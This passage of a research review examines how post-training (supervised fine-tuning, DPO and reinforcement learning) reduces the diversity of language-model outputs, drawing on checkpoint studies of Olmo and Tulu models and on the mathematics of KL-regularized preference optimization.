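The researchers measured how similar a model's answers to the same request were by averaging the embedding similarity of every pair. The average was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 other models on 12 metaphor prompts and found nearly the same level, with a mean similarity of 0.805. With a sampling method meant to increase variety, at a temperature of 2, the similarity was still above 0.8 for 61.2 percent of pairs.

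The average embedding similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Some of this reflects the shared prompt, since even different ideas for the same prompt often have a similarity of about 0.7. But some responses also shared exact wording. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave identical mottos for a self-help page.

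The best-known example is a request for a metaphor involving time. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 of the original answers, from 43 models, by what they compared time to, and 90.2 percent compared it to a river. We can't call this a defect without human answers to the same request, because people might also favour the comparison, which goes back at least to Heraclitus.

Qiu and colleagues tested which features models share, using 18 models and 279 requests from the same collection. For each feature they measured the average distance between two answers from one model ($D_{\text{intra}}$), between answers from different models to the same request ($D_{\text{inter}}$), and between answers picked at random from all requests ($D_{\text{random}}$). They combined these as

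$$N=\frac{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{intra}}} .$$

An $N$ of 1 means two models' answers are as close as two answers from one model, and 0 means they are as far apart as random pairs. With embeddings, the distance was 0.101 within a model, 0.176 between models and 0.895 for random pairs, so $N$ is 0.905. Matching sentence by sentence gave 0.805, measuring shared word sequences gave 0.341, and comparing how answers open gave 0.115. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words. The embedding figure probably overstates the agreement, because random pairs mostly answer different requests and so have little in common.

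They also compared models from five families released between 2024 and 2026. Of the 22 features whose within-model distance changed significantly, 17 moved towards more repetition. Between models, 14 of the 21 features that changed moved towards greater difference. Newer models therefore tend to repeat themselves more but differ more from each other in many respects, much as post-trained models favour different numbers when asked for a random one. Because data and training changed together between releases, the comparison does not isolate the effect of post-training.

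### Creativity tests for models and people

*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) supplies the missing human comparison, which is its main strength. Wenger and Kenett gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models, each from a different developer. The Alternative Uses Task asks for creative uses of an everyday object, such as a fork. In Forward Flow, participants start with a given word and keep writing the next word that comes to mind. The Divergent Association Task asks for ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible.

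Wenger and Kenett scored the originality of each response by its distance from the prompt or, when there was no prompt, by the distance between its own words. They measured variability as the average embedding distance between the responses of different people, or of different models.

| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Variability, models | Variability, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
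| Alternative Uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models' responses were about as original as people's, and slightly more original on two of the tests, but they were much more similar to each other. Someone who saw only one response would have no reason to suspect this.

Similar formatting could have made the models' responses look more alike than they were. To check this, Wenger and Kenett reworded the prompt until the models' answers were about as long as people's, then compared only the one-word uses. The gap in variability between people and models roughly halved, from 0.28 to 0.14, but remained large compared with the variation within each group. Telling the models to be bold and original raised their variability from 0.459 to 0.576. But telling them to be bland and generic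 also raised it, to 0.492, so part of the increase may come from changing the prompt at all.

These figures measure how similar different models' outputs are to each other. They do not show how often one model would repeat itself, and seven models are a much smaller group than 102 people. *IDEAFix* (2026), a test of prompts meant to free models from obvious ideas, found a similar result in brainstorming. Some prompts made single ideas more novel, but the models' solutions remained similar to each other and were heavily skewed towards digital technology.

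### People who write and brainstorm with a model

When people work with a model, their results can become more alike because the model gives everyone similar text or because the people themselves start to think alike. The results will also become more alike if the model offers five varied suggestions and everyone picks the most conventional one. Heavy editing can have the opposite effect and hide how similar the model's text was.

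Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, had 36 participants come up with ideas using ChatGPT and Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with short creative prompts. Each person's ideas were about equally varied with either tool, but different people's ideas were more alike when they used ChatGPT. The cards may have led people to more different ideas than they would have had without help, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ChatGPT.

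Padmakumar and He (2023) separated the model's contribution from the writer's in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* They hired 38 writers, who wrote 300 essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with suggestions from the base model davinci, and one with suggestions from text-davinci-003. Pressing a key brought up five continuations, which the writer could accept, edit or ignore.

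To compare the arguments, the researchers had another model summarize each essay as a list of key points. They then grouped similar points and calculated the share that were distinct. At one grouping setting, the share was 94.1 percent for essays written alone, 92.7 percent with davinci and 87.7 percent with text-davinci-003. The order was the same at other settings. Only the drop with text-davinci-003 was statistically significant.

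The software recorded every keystroke, which showed whether the writer or the model had produced each part. Each model supplied about a third of the text in the essays written with it. The writers' own points were equally similar whichever model they used, but the points from text-davinci-003 were more alike than those from davinci. The narrowing in the essays therefore came mainly from model text that the writers accepted, and there was little sign that they had changed how they argued.

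This may not hold for longer use. PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* describes a more recent analysis that pooled many user studies. In the studies that gave people new creative tasks after they had worked with a model, the later work also tended to be more alike. The researchers called this evidence preliminary, but if it holds up, comparing the work of a model's users would overstate how narrow the model itself is.

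### Better stories and less variety

In the creativity tests, answers varied less between models but were about as original as people's. Wenger and Kenett also cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which writers with help from GPT-4 produced more creative stories than writers working alone, but their stories were more similar. For Olmo 3 too, the model acting as judge nearly always preferred the narrower stories. The main difficulty in using stories to look for a common cause is that post-training may narrow them by removing weak stories, if the good ones happen to resemble each other. That explanation cannot apply to random numbers.

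Ratings don't show whether raters want this trade. A rater usually judges one response or compares two, so they can't see that a hundred users will get the same plot. Xu and colleagues point out that a story can seem novel to someone who has read few others by the same model. A rater who prefers one of two stories hasn't said whether everyone should get it. The same limit applies to the raters of West and Potts's poems, whose preferences followed pleasantness more than originality.

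The ratings collected for *Artificial Hivemind* suggest that models might have kept some of the lost variety without any loss of quality. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. People often disagreed about an answer, and different answers could have similar average ratings. Reward models' scores correlated less well with the average ratings among answers of similar quality. Jiang and colleagues argue that a reward model may therefore score equally good answers differently, and that training on those scores then favours one of them over the others. Some of the drop in correlation is expected, though, because any predictor looks worse when the data no longer include large differences in quality.

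Arbitrary details help test whether quality explains the narrowing in stories. A story about a lighthouse keeper is no better for calling him Elias, and Kafka's policeman could just as well send the man to the third left as the second. Such details are almost as arbitrary as random numbers, and models repeat them too. Quality therefore probably explains only part of the narrowing, although raters could still mildly prefer familiar names.

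The co-written essays also show less variety without an obvious gain in usefulness. Writers accepted 70.5 percent of the suggestions they requested from text-davinci-003 and 71.3 percent of those from davinci. But acceptance is a rough measure of quality, since writers could accept a weak suggestion and then correct it.

### Which studies can show an effect of post-training

Much of the best-known evidence compares post-trained models with people or with each other, so it cannot show whether the repetition began in post-training. Testing this requires comparing a post-trained model with a base model, ideally the one it came from.

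| Study | Output | Comparison | Base model included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Stories | Post-trained models and people | No |
| Hamilton | Stories | Three post-trained models | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | Open-ended answers | Models with themselves and each other | No |
| Wenger and Kenett | Creativity tests | Post-trained models and people | No |
| Anderson and colleagues | Brainstorming by users | ChatGPT and a deck of cards | No |
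| Padmakumar and He | Essays by users | Base model, post-trained model and no model | Yes, but possibly not the same base |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Stories | Olmo 3 before and after each stage | Yes |
| Shypula and colleagues | Stories and programs | Base and post-trained models | Yes |
| West and Potts | Poems | Llama 3.1 before and after | Yes |

Padmakumar and He directly compared text from davinci and text-davinci-003. The five suggestions that a writer received from text-davinci-003 had an average word overlap of 0.20, compared with 0.11 for davinci. The researchers did not establish that OpenAI had made text-davinci-003 from davinci, so the two models may differ in more than their post-training.

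### How stories compare with surveys and numbers

Researchers have tested text-davinci-003 on several kinds of output, which allows a rough comparison within one model. Its survey answers were highly concentrated, but it had lost its predecessor's preference for the number 97. Its suggestions for essays were nearly twice as alike as the base model's, but most of its stories did not fall into any recognizable topic. These measures are too different to rank, but they give little support to a version of hypothesis (a) in which one cause narrows all kinds of output equally.

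Models can fail to vary their output across personas in both stories and surveys. In Hamilton's study, gpt-3.5-turbo reused the same names for authors of every background, and simulated survey respondents with different descriptions also tend to answer too much alike. Weak steerability could explain both, but it would not explain repeated random numbers, because those prompts don't include a persona.

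Several models share the same favourites in both stories and one-word choices, such as the river metaphor and the oak. Surveys have a further problem, because a lost answer may represent a group of people who hold that view. The co-written essays come closest to linking the survey evidence with the story evidence, because they discuss questions of opinion in free text. But Padmakumar and He counted distinct points, which can support the same side or opposite sides, so their figures do not show whether the essays also moved towards one stance.

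## Finding the training stage at which each kind of output narrows

If hypothesis (a) is right and there is a single common cause, survey answers, random numbers and stories should all lose their variety at the same point in post-training. Researchers can test this with checkpoints, copies of a model that its developer saved during training. They give the same prompts to the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning and the model after preference optimization, and compare how varied the answers are.

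### Three lines of training from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters. One is the base model, and the other 12 belong to three lines descended from it.

- Models in the Think line write out their reasoning before they answer. The developers fine-tuned the base model on about 2.3 million examples of reasoning by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then applied DPO with about 200,000 pairs of responses, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.
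- Models in the Instruct line answer directly. Their fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, not from the base model, and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including three OpenAI models. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
- The RL-Zero line skips supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Its six versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with different rewards for mathematics, programming, following instructions and general tasks.

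The 15 tasks cover summaries, programming, reasoning, following instructions, stories and questions about values. Karouzos and colleagues collected 16 responses to each prompt and removed any written reasoning before comparing the final answers. The table shows how the average embedding distance between responses changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
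|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same sequence of training methods and finished with about the same diversity, but they lost diversity at different stages. The same method can therefore remove different amounts of variety. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the fine-tuning data, since Think's came from only two models.

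The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the data, because the Instruct line started from a model that Think's fine-tuning had already narrowed. On the median task, Instruct's fine-tuning restored 40 percent of the diversity lost in that step. The 38 percent loss in the table remained after this recovery.

### Value questions and stories in the same models

The averages combine tasks that narrowed at different stages. The next table shows the losses for four of the 15 tasks, again as percentages of the base model's embedding diversity. The value questions come from PRISM, a collection of prompts that includes contested topics, and the models answered them in free text.

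| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value questions | −75 | −3 | 0 | −65 | −11 | −1 |
| Stories | −56 | −6 | −1 | −49 | −9 | −4 |
| News summaries (XSum) | −80 | −6 | +6 | −37 | −44 | 0 |
| Algebra | −63 | +5 | +1 | −10 | −42 | −10 |

In both lines, stories and answers to value questions lost most of their diversity during supervised fine-tuning. The large average loss of diversity from DPO in the Instruct line came mainly from other tasks, such as summarization, mathematics and predicting a program's output.

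Changing the fine-tuning data also affected stories and answers to value questions similarly. Instruct's fine-tuning restored 13 percent of the lost diversity on value questions and 12 percent on stories, compared with 53 percent on the news summaries and 85 percent on algebra. This counts against hypothesis (c), that opinions have a separate cause, because the answers to value questions behaved like other open-ended writing.

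The small drops in diversity during DPO could be misleading, because little diversity was left by then. We can account for this by measuring each drop as a share of the diversity left at the start of the stage. By this measure, DPO in the Instruct line removed 32 percent of the diversity on value questions and 18 percent on stories. These are substantial drops, but supervised fine-tuning removed more of both, at 65 and 49 percent.

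Quality improved at the same stage. When Instruct had only been through supervised fine-tuning, a language model judge already preferred its stories to the base model's in 93.1 percent of comparisons, and its answers to value questions in 84 percent. The later stages raised these figures only to 97.3 and 91 percent. The timing therefore doesn't show whether the narrowing was a harmful loss of variety or the removal of bad answers.

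The RL-Zero models kept at least 90 percent of the base model's diversity on value questions and at least 97 percent on stories. But the judge rated their stories about equal to the base model's, and none of their rewards targeted creative writing, so the training apparently changed the stories very little in any respect. Rewarding better stories might still make them less varied.

### Contradictions between answers

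Karouzos and colleagues also used contradiction scoring to see whether answers took different sides. Their score is 1 minus the average difference between the classifier's probabilities of implication and contradiction. It is 0 if all the answers imply each other, 1 if implications and contradictions balance or neither occurs, and above 1 if contradictions outweigh implications.

| Task and line | Base | SFT | DPO | RL |
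|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value questions, Think | 1.09 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| Value questions, Instruct | 1.09 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Stories, Think | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| Stories, Instruct | 1.16 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.02 |

The finished Think and Instruct models had almost identical embedding diversity on value questions, at 0.091 and 0.090. But Think's answers still contradicted each other more often than they agreed, while Instruct's mostly agreed.

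The timing again looks similar for value questions and stories. In the Instruct line, the score for both fell most during supervised fine-tuning, and DPO raised it slightly in all four rows. If the score measures disagreement well, DPO did not remove disagreement in these models.

That condition is hard to meet. The classifier learned from single sentences, so the researchers compared the first sentence of one answer with the first of another, the second with the second, and so on. Two answers that make the same points in a different order could look unrelated or even contradictory. Many of the changes are also only a few hundredths. Even an accurate score would not show which views had disappeared, as Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge.

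### Errors and written reasoning

Some of the diversity a model loses in supervised fine-tuning consists of mistakes. To estimate how much, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks whose answers software can check. They measured diversity among all 16 responses, then among only the correct ones, and calculated how much of the loss remained in the second measurement.

Narrowing among correct responses made up 57 to 64 percent of the loss of variety on mathematics, but less than 10 percent on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The base model's first attempt at a HumanEval problem was right only 1.6 percent of the time, so nearly all of its variety there came from wrong programs.

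Two tasks can therefore narrow at the same stage for different reasons, since one may lose wrong answers while the other loses good alternatives. This check doesn't work for stories or value questions, because they have no correct answers to select.

Most of the Think models' narrowing on value questions and stories did not depend on their written reasoning. These models reason before answering and might settle on one answer while doing so. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section, which made the model answer immediately. Embedding diversity rose only from 0.091 to 0.102 on value questions and from 0.199 to 0.245 on stories, compared with 0.408 and 0.540 in the base model.

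The researchers conclude that removing the reasoning restored no diversity on any task, but in their own figures, the diversity of Reddit post summaries doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got worse, with the judge preferring them to human-written ones in 12.5 percent of comparisons, down from 38.2 percent. The extra variety may have consisted largely of poor summaries.

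### What the Olmo study leaves untested

Of the 15 tasks, PRISM is the closest to an opinion survey, but it has no fixed options and no human distribution to compare with. None of the tasks involves generating a random number. The models all have 7 billion parameters and share one base, and the researchers sampled them all at a temperature of 0.6. The study therefore gives good evidence that free-form answers about values and stories narrow together in one model family, but no direct evidence about multiple-choice surveys or random numbers.

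### One-word answers at each stage

*The One-Word Census* reports results by training stage for one-word choices, such as naming a tree. Parikh put all 96 requests to checkpoints from three openly released model lines, 20 times each. The table gives the average entropy in bits, with the effective number of answers in brackets.

| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 3.19 (9.1) | 1.35 (2.5) | 1.15 (2.2) | 1.09 (2.1) |
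| Olmo 3 7B | 3.04 (8.2) | 1.87 (3.7) | 1.49 (2.8) | 1.43 (2.7) |
| Tulu 3 8B | 3.92 (15.1) | 2.93 (7.6) | 2.88 (7.4) | 3.00 (8.0) |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest drop in every line. In Olmo 3 7B, it accounted for 73 percent of the entropy loss. In the Instruct line of the same size, it accounted for 84 percent of the lost embedding diversity on value questions and 78 percent on stories. The percentages are not comparable because the units differ, but all three kinds of output narrowed mostly during supervised fine-tuning.

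The fall in the table probably mixes real narrowing with learning to answer. Parikh sampled the base models as plain text completion, and a model that doesn't reliably respond to the request will produce stray words that count as variety. (There is also an error in the other direction. Twenty samples cannot show more than 4.32 bits of entropy, so the figure for Tulu's base model may be too low.)

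To get around this, Parikh calculated how likely each model was to give each of the roughly six most popular answers in a category. The base models already ranked the most popular answer first in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent by chance. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68 percent both before and after supervised fine-tuning, but the most popular answer's share of the probability among the six rose from 0.44 to 0.58. Fine-tuning therefore concentrated probability on an answer that was already the most likely, although much less sharply than the fall from 9.1 to 2.5 effective answers suggests. The calculation leaves out less popular answers, so it may miss some of the narrowing.

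A model can give a favourite answer less often even as its overall variety declines. When asked to pick any word, the base version of Olmo 3.1 32B never produced "serendipity" in 199 valid answers. After supervised fine-tuning, it produced the word 14 percent of the time, more often than any other. That figure fell to 7 percent after DPO and 2 percent after reinforcement learning, even though the model's average entropy over all the requests kept decreasing. Anyone tracking only this word would wrongly conclude that the later stages had restored variety.

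### Comparing different kinds of output in the Tulu models

The Tulu 3 models are built on Llama 3.1, which researchers have also tested on surveys and randomness. In Ziaei's study, simulated survey answers from the Llama 3.1 family lost about half their spread during supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which one-word answers also narrowed a great deal.

Scores in the games that West and Potts used to test unpredictability followed a different pattern. In hide-and-seek, the smaller Tulu model's score fell by 52 points after supervised fine-tuning and by another 32 after DPO. In rock-paper-scissors, it fell by about 4 points after supervised fine-tuning and by another 9.5 after DPO. Yet DPO hardly changed the entropy of one-word answers from a Tulu model of the same size, as the table above shows.

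DPO made the choice of a hiding place much more predictable, but did not have as large an effect on which tree was named. This is the clearest mismatch in timing so far, and neither task involves a political or moral opinion. The result fits hypothesis (b), several shared causes, better than the simplest version of hypothesis (a).

The mismatch could still come from the measures. The opponent in the games exploited the model's most likely move, so a moderate rise in the probability of that move can make the model lose many rounds while changing entropy much less. The rock-paper-scissors prompts also included earlier rounds, which gave the model patterns to follow.

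According to *The One-Word Census*, the study of random generation by Samanta, Holtzman and West adds a second phase, in which preference tuning further narrows the model's choices among the answers that supervised fine-tuning had fixed it on. On this account both stages matter, and how much each matters could depend on the task.

### Studies that blame preference optimization

Several researchers locate the main loss after supervised fine-tuning. Karouzos and colleagues summarize three of these studies:

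- Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that RLHF makes responses to the same input, and to different inputs, more alike.
- O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, traced the narrowing of creative work to the reward step.
- Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found the steepest drop in story writing at DPO.

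Some of this disagreement probably comes from the choice of task. The work by Kirk and colleagues includes summarization, where Olmo 3's Instruct line fits their result, since DPO removed more diversity than supervised fine-tuning on two of its three summary tasks. The finding by Peeperkorn and colleagues is harder to reconcile, because both Olmo lines lost far more variety in stories during supervised fine-tuning.

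The fine-tuning data could explain a difference like that. A model fine-tuned on examples from many writers may keep much of its variety until preference optimization, while one fine-tuned on the output of one or two models may have little left for later stages to remove. On the news summaries, for example, Olmo 3 Think lost 80 percent of its diversity in supervised fine-tuning and 6 percent in DPO, while Olmo 3 Instruct lost 37 and 44 percent.

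DeepSeek-R1 and the OpenAI models that supplied Olmo's examples had already been through post-training. Supervised fine-tuning may therefore have copied some narrowing from these models, as with text-davinci-002, and a checkpoint comparison would attribute all of that narrowing to supervised fine-tuning.

The stage that appears responsible also depends on the checkpoint at which a study starts. A researcher who had only the last three Instruct checkpoints would find that DPO removed nearly a third of the diversity on value questions, and might reasonably call it the main cause. If the researcher also had the base model, they would see that about two-thirds of the diversity was lost before DPO began.

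### Repetition within a model and similarity between models

Two recent studies used the same model families and seem to disagree about the later training stages. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) tested Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 in two sizes each. The study sampled 50 responses from every post-trained checkpoint to each of 100 open-ended requests from the Artificial Hivemind collection. After supervised fine-tuning, the average similarity between a model's responses was already above 0.7 for most requests. DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only modestly.

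The requests that produced the most uniform responses after one stage were nearly the same ones after the next, with rank correlations between 0.870 and 0.994. The later stages made responses a little more alike overall without changing which requests were worst affected. However, some requests allow fewer reasonable answers, and those would stay near the top of the ranking whatever caused the narrowing.

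Fortier and colleagues also left the base model out of their comparison because they could not prompt it in the same way. The comparison therefore shows that the responses were similar by the end of supervised fine-tuning, but not how much more varied they had been before it. A similarity of 0.7 is not extreme, since Schaeffer and colleagues found about the same level between responses that express different ideas.

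Qiu and colleagues instead measured how far Olmo 3's responses were from Tulu 3's at each stage. The embedding distance between the two families was 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. The families also grew more alike in matching sentences and shared wording, so on this evidence preference optimization has a large effect on content.

The two results are compatible, because Fortier and colleagues measured repetition within a model, while Qiu and colleagues measured similarity between models. For example, after supervised fine-tuning, one model might always compare time to a river and another might always compare it to a thief. If DPO then made the second model use the river too, the models would become much more similar, but neither would repeat itself more than before.

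Qiu and colleagues also found that some differences in form grew during the later stages. The families diverged further in their use of headers and in how they opened and closed responses, while their use of lists became more alike. One-word choices don't follow the trend in content either. The share of Tulu's answers that matched the most popular answer among the 105 models fell slightly, from 22 percent after supervised fine-tuning to 19 percent after DPO and then to 18 percent.

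Preference optimization may therefore matter more to claims that models all think alike than to the loss of variety within each model.

### The missing experiment

None of these four checkpoint studies tests the same models on surveys, random numbers and stories. Karouzos and colleagues come closest, testing the same models on value questions and stories. They also report that a model with little diversity on one task tends to have little on the others. Among the six Think and Instruct checkpoints, the three with the most varied answers about values also had the most varied stories, in the same order. But the six checkpoints share a base model, so they are not independent cases, and further training could have reduced the variety of both answers and stories for unrelated reasons.

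A better experiment would use every released checkpoint of several model families and at least four kinds of output:

- survey questions with fixed options, in several orders
- free-form answers to the same questions, scored by stance
- random numbers, with probabilities calculated directly
- stories, scored by distinct plots among acceptable responses

If $N_{k,s}$ is the effective number of acceptable answers for output kind $k$ after stage $s$, the loss at that stage in bits is

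$$L_{k,s}=\log_2\frac{N_{k,s-1}}{N_{k,s}} .$$

A fall from 8 answers to 4 and a fall from 4 to 2 then both count as one bit, which makes it easier to compare kinds of output that start with different amounts of variety. The comparison is still imperfect when an output has little variety left, because a model down to 1.1 effective answers can lose only another 0.14 bits. The researchers would therefore need to report the remaining variety as well.

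Researchers could then compare when the losses occur with when each hypothesis predicts they will, and compare total losses across many pairs of base and post-trained models. Because the pairs differ in their amount of training, researchers should check whether losses on surveys correlate with losses on random numbers as strongly as losses on stories do. They should also split the prompts for each kind of output in half and correlate the losses on the two halves, since a noisy measure cannot correlate strongly with anything.

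This would take many independent models. With 15 pairs, the number in Ansari's study of random numbers, a correlation has to exceed about 0.51 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Several checkpoints from the same family can't replace separate families, because they share most of their training.

Researchers could learn even more by changing the training. They could fine-tune two copies of a base model, one on examples from a single source and the other on examples from many sources, and then apply the same preference optimization to both. If the wider data preserved variety in stories and random numbers but not in survey answers, the result would support hypothesis (c) in a way that no comparison of existing checkpoints can. Karouzos and colleagues also recommend testing changes to the data directly, because their own comparison depends on data that the Olmo developers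 chose for other purposes.

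## Checking preference training as the common cause

Preference optimization could narrow a model's answers in two ways. The training objective might favour a few answers even when raters judge fairly, or the raters might favour familiar answers over equally good unfamiliar ones. Either could in principle affect opinions, stories and random numbers together, and so be the single cause in hypothesis (a).

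### What the objective aims for

For a single prompt with possible answers $y$, the training objective (expected reward minus the KL penalty) is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} .$$

To find the maximum, define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

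$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) .$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible result. Training should therefore multiply each answer's probability in the starting model by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescale so the probabilities sum to 1. The RLHF Book lecture notes *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* call the result a "reward-tilted reference".

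*TMPO* (2026), which applies similar training to image generators, multiplies by $e^{\beta r}$, as Dierking and colleagues do, so their β is the inverse of the β used here. In this report's notation, only the ratio $r/\beta$ matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

### How a slight majority becomes near-unanimity

The reward model turns raters' choices into numbers, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. This assumes that the probability of a rater preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If a share $p$ of raters prefers answer A to answer B, the fitted difference is

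$$r_A-r_B=\ln\frac{p}{1-p} .$$

Suppose the base model takes two stances on a question equally often, and raters prefer the first by 55 to 45. The reward gap is ln(55/45), or about 0.20. With β at 1, the trained model takes the majority stance 55 percent of the time, matching the raters. With β at 0.1, dividing the gap by β gives 2.0. The majority stance is then $e^{2.0}$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, and its share is 88 percent. With β at 0.05, its share is 98 percent. Across these three values of β, the effective number of stances falls from almost 2 to 1.4 and then to 1.1.

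The table gives the majority stance's share for other splits, again starting from a model that takes both stances equally often.

| Raters who prefer the stance | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved the general result for two answers:

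$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,p(y)^{1/\beta},$$

where $p(y)$ is the share of raters who prefer $y$. They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' shares to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. They also extended the result to longer lists of answers, with $p(y)$ as the share of people who like $y$ best, provided that people's preferences fit a generalized Bradley–Terry model.

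Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, which may seem odd for a term that holds the model close to a varied starting point. Their reasoning is that the penalty combines two things:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=H(\pi)+\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\pi_0(y) .$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ (in natural logarithms here) rewards variety, and the second term rewards answers that are likely under the starting model. Both have the same weight, β, so a developer who lowers β to let the model move away from its starting point also lowers the reward for variety. For the model to match the raters' shares, the entropy would need a weight of 1, at least ten times the usual value. Slocum and colleagues therefore propose weighting the two terms separately.

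Concentrating on the majority's choice is sometimes desirable. The researchers trained on a preference dataset in which raters disagree 37 percent of the time, and much of that disagreement is probably noise. If 80 percent of raters pick the correct answer to a factual question and 20 percent make a mistake, a model that answers correctly 99.9999 percent of the time is an improvement. But the reward model is trained only on the 80/20 split, so it treats genuine differences of opinion the same way.

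The formula also describes the end point of perfect training for two responses that differ only in stance. Raters normally compare whole responses, and many things besides stance might affect their choice.

Some experimental evidence supports the theory. Slocum and colleagues used DPO to train a Mistral model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, and measured the probabilities it gave to the answer letters of factual multiple-choice questions. After DPO, the model was too sure of its answers, so its confidence matched its accuracy less well. Opinion tests such as OpinionQA use the same format, so DPO could plausibly concentrate survey answers too.

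### Why the usual settings aim at a single answer

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same optimum but compare any two answers within it:

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\ln\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta} .$$

At a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better answer more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other, if the two started out equally likely. A model trained perfectly on this objective would give only the better answer. They conclude that loss of diversity is often the correct solution to the problem developers set, so better optimization would not prevent it.

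The equation also shows that preference optimization can sometimes increase variety. Suppose raters again split 55 to 45, but the starting model takes the minority stance 90 percent of the time. As β decreases, the majority stance becomes more likely, and the two are equally likely when β is about 0.09. If β is much smaller than that, the model mostly takes the majority stance. The effect on variety therefore depends on how the rewards line up with the starting probabilities.

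Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues attribute more of the narrowing to the direction of the KL divergence. Training minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which heavily penalizes the model for giving answers that the target makes unlikely, but penalizes it less for omitting some of the target's likely answers. They argue that this pushes a model to settle on part of the target and neglect the rest. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this only happens when the model cannot represent the target exactly. A model that can will match the target under either direction of the divergence, so the shape of the target matters more.

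The disagreement therefore depends on how flexible language models are in practice. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines training in which an answer is either valid or invalid and the model cannot reach the ideal distribution. With a small β, even a slight gain in validity then outweighs a large loss of variety. Suppose a base model outputs each number from 1 to 30 equally often but gives an invalid answer 2 percent of the time, and the only reachable alternative is to output 17 every time. The alternative gains 0.02 in reward and incurs a KL penalty of β × ln 30, or about 3.4β, so training favors it if β is below about 0.006.

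This would narrow random numbers even though every number earns the same reward. But a language model can surely learn to write only numbers without also settling on 17, so the assumption is doubtful for random numbers. It is more plausible for long texts, where it may be easier for a model to learn to write one kind of good story reliably than many kinds.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to contradict all this. It proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse because every answer possible in the starting model keeps some probability in the optimum. The proof is correct, but that probability can be as small as one in $10^{43}$, which is too small for anyone to ever see the answer in a sample.

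### Equal rewards and random numbers

If two answers have equal rewards, the last term in the equation is zero for any β, and the answers keep the probability ratio they had in the starting model. A fair judge has no reason to reward 17 more than 18, so based on the objective alone, post-training should leave the distribution of random numbers unchanged.

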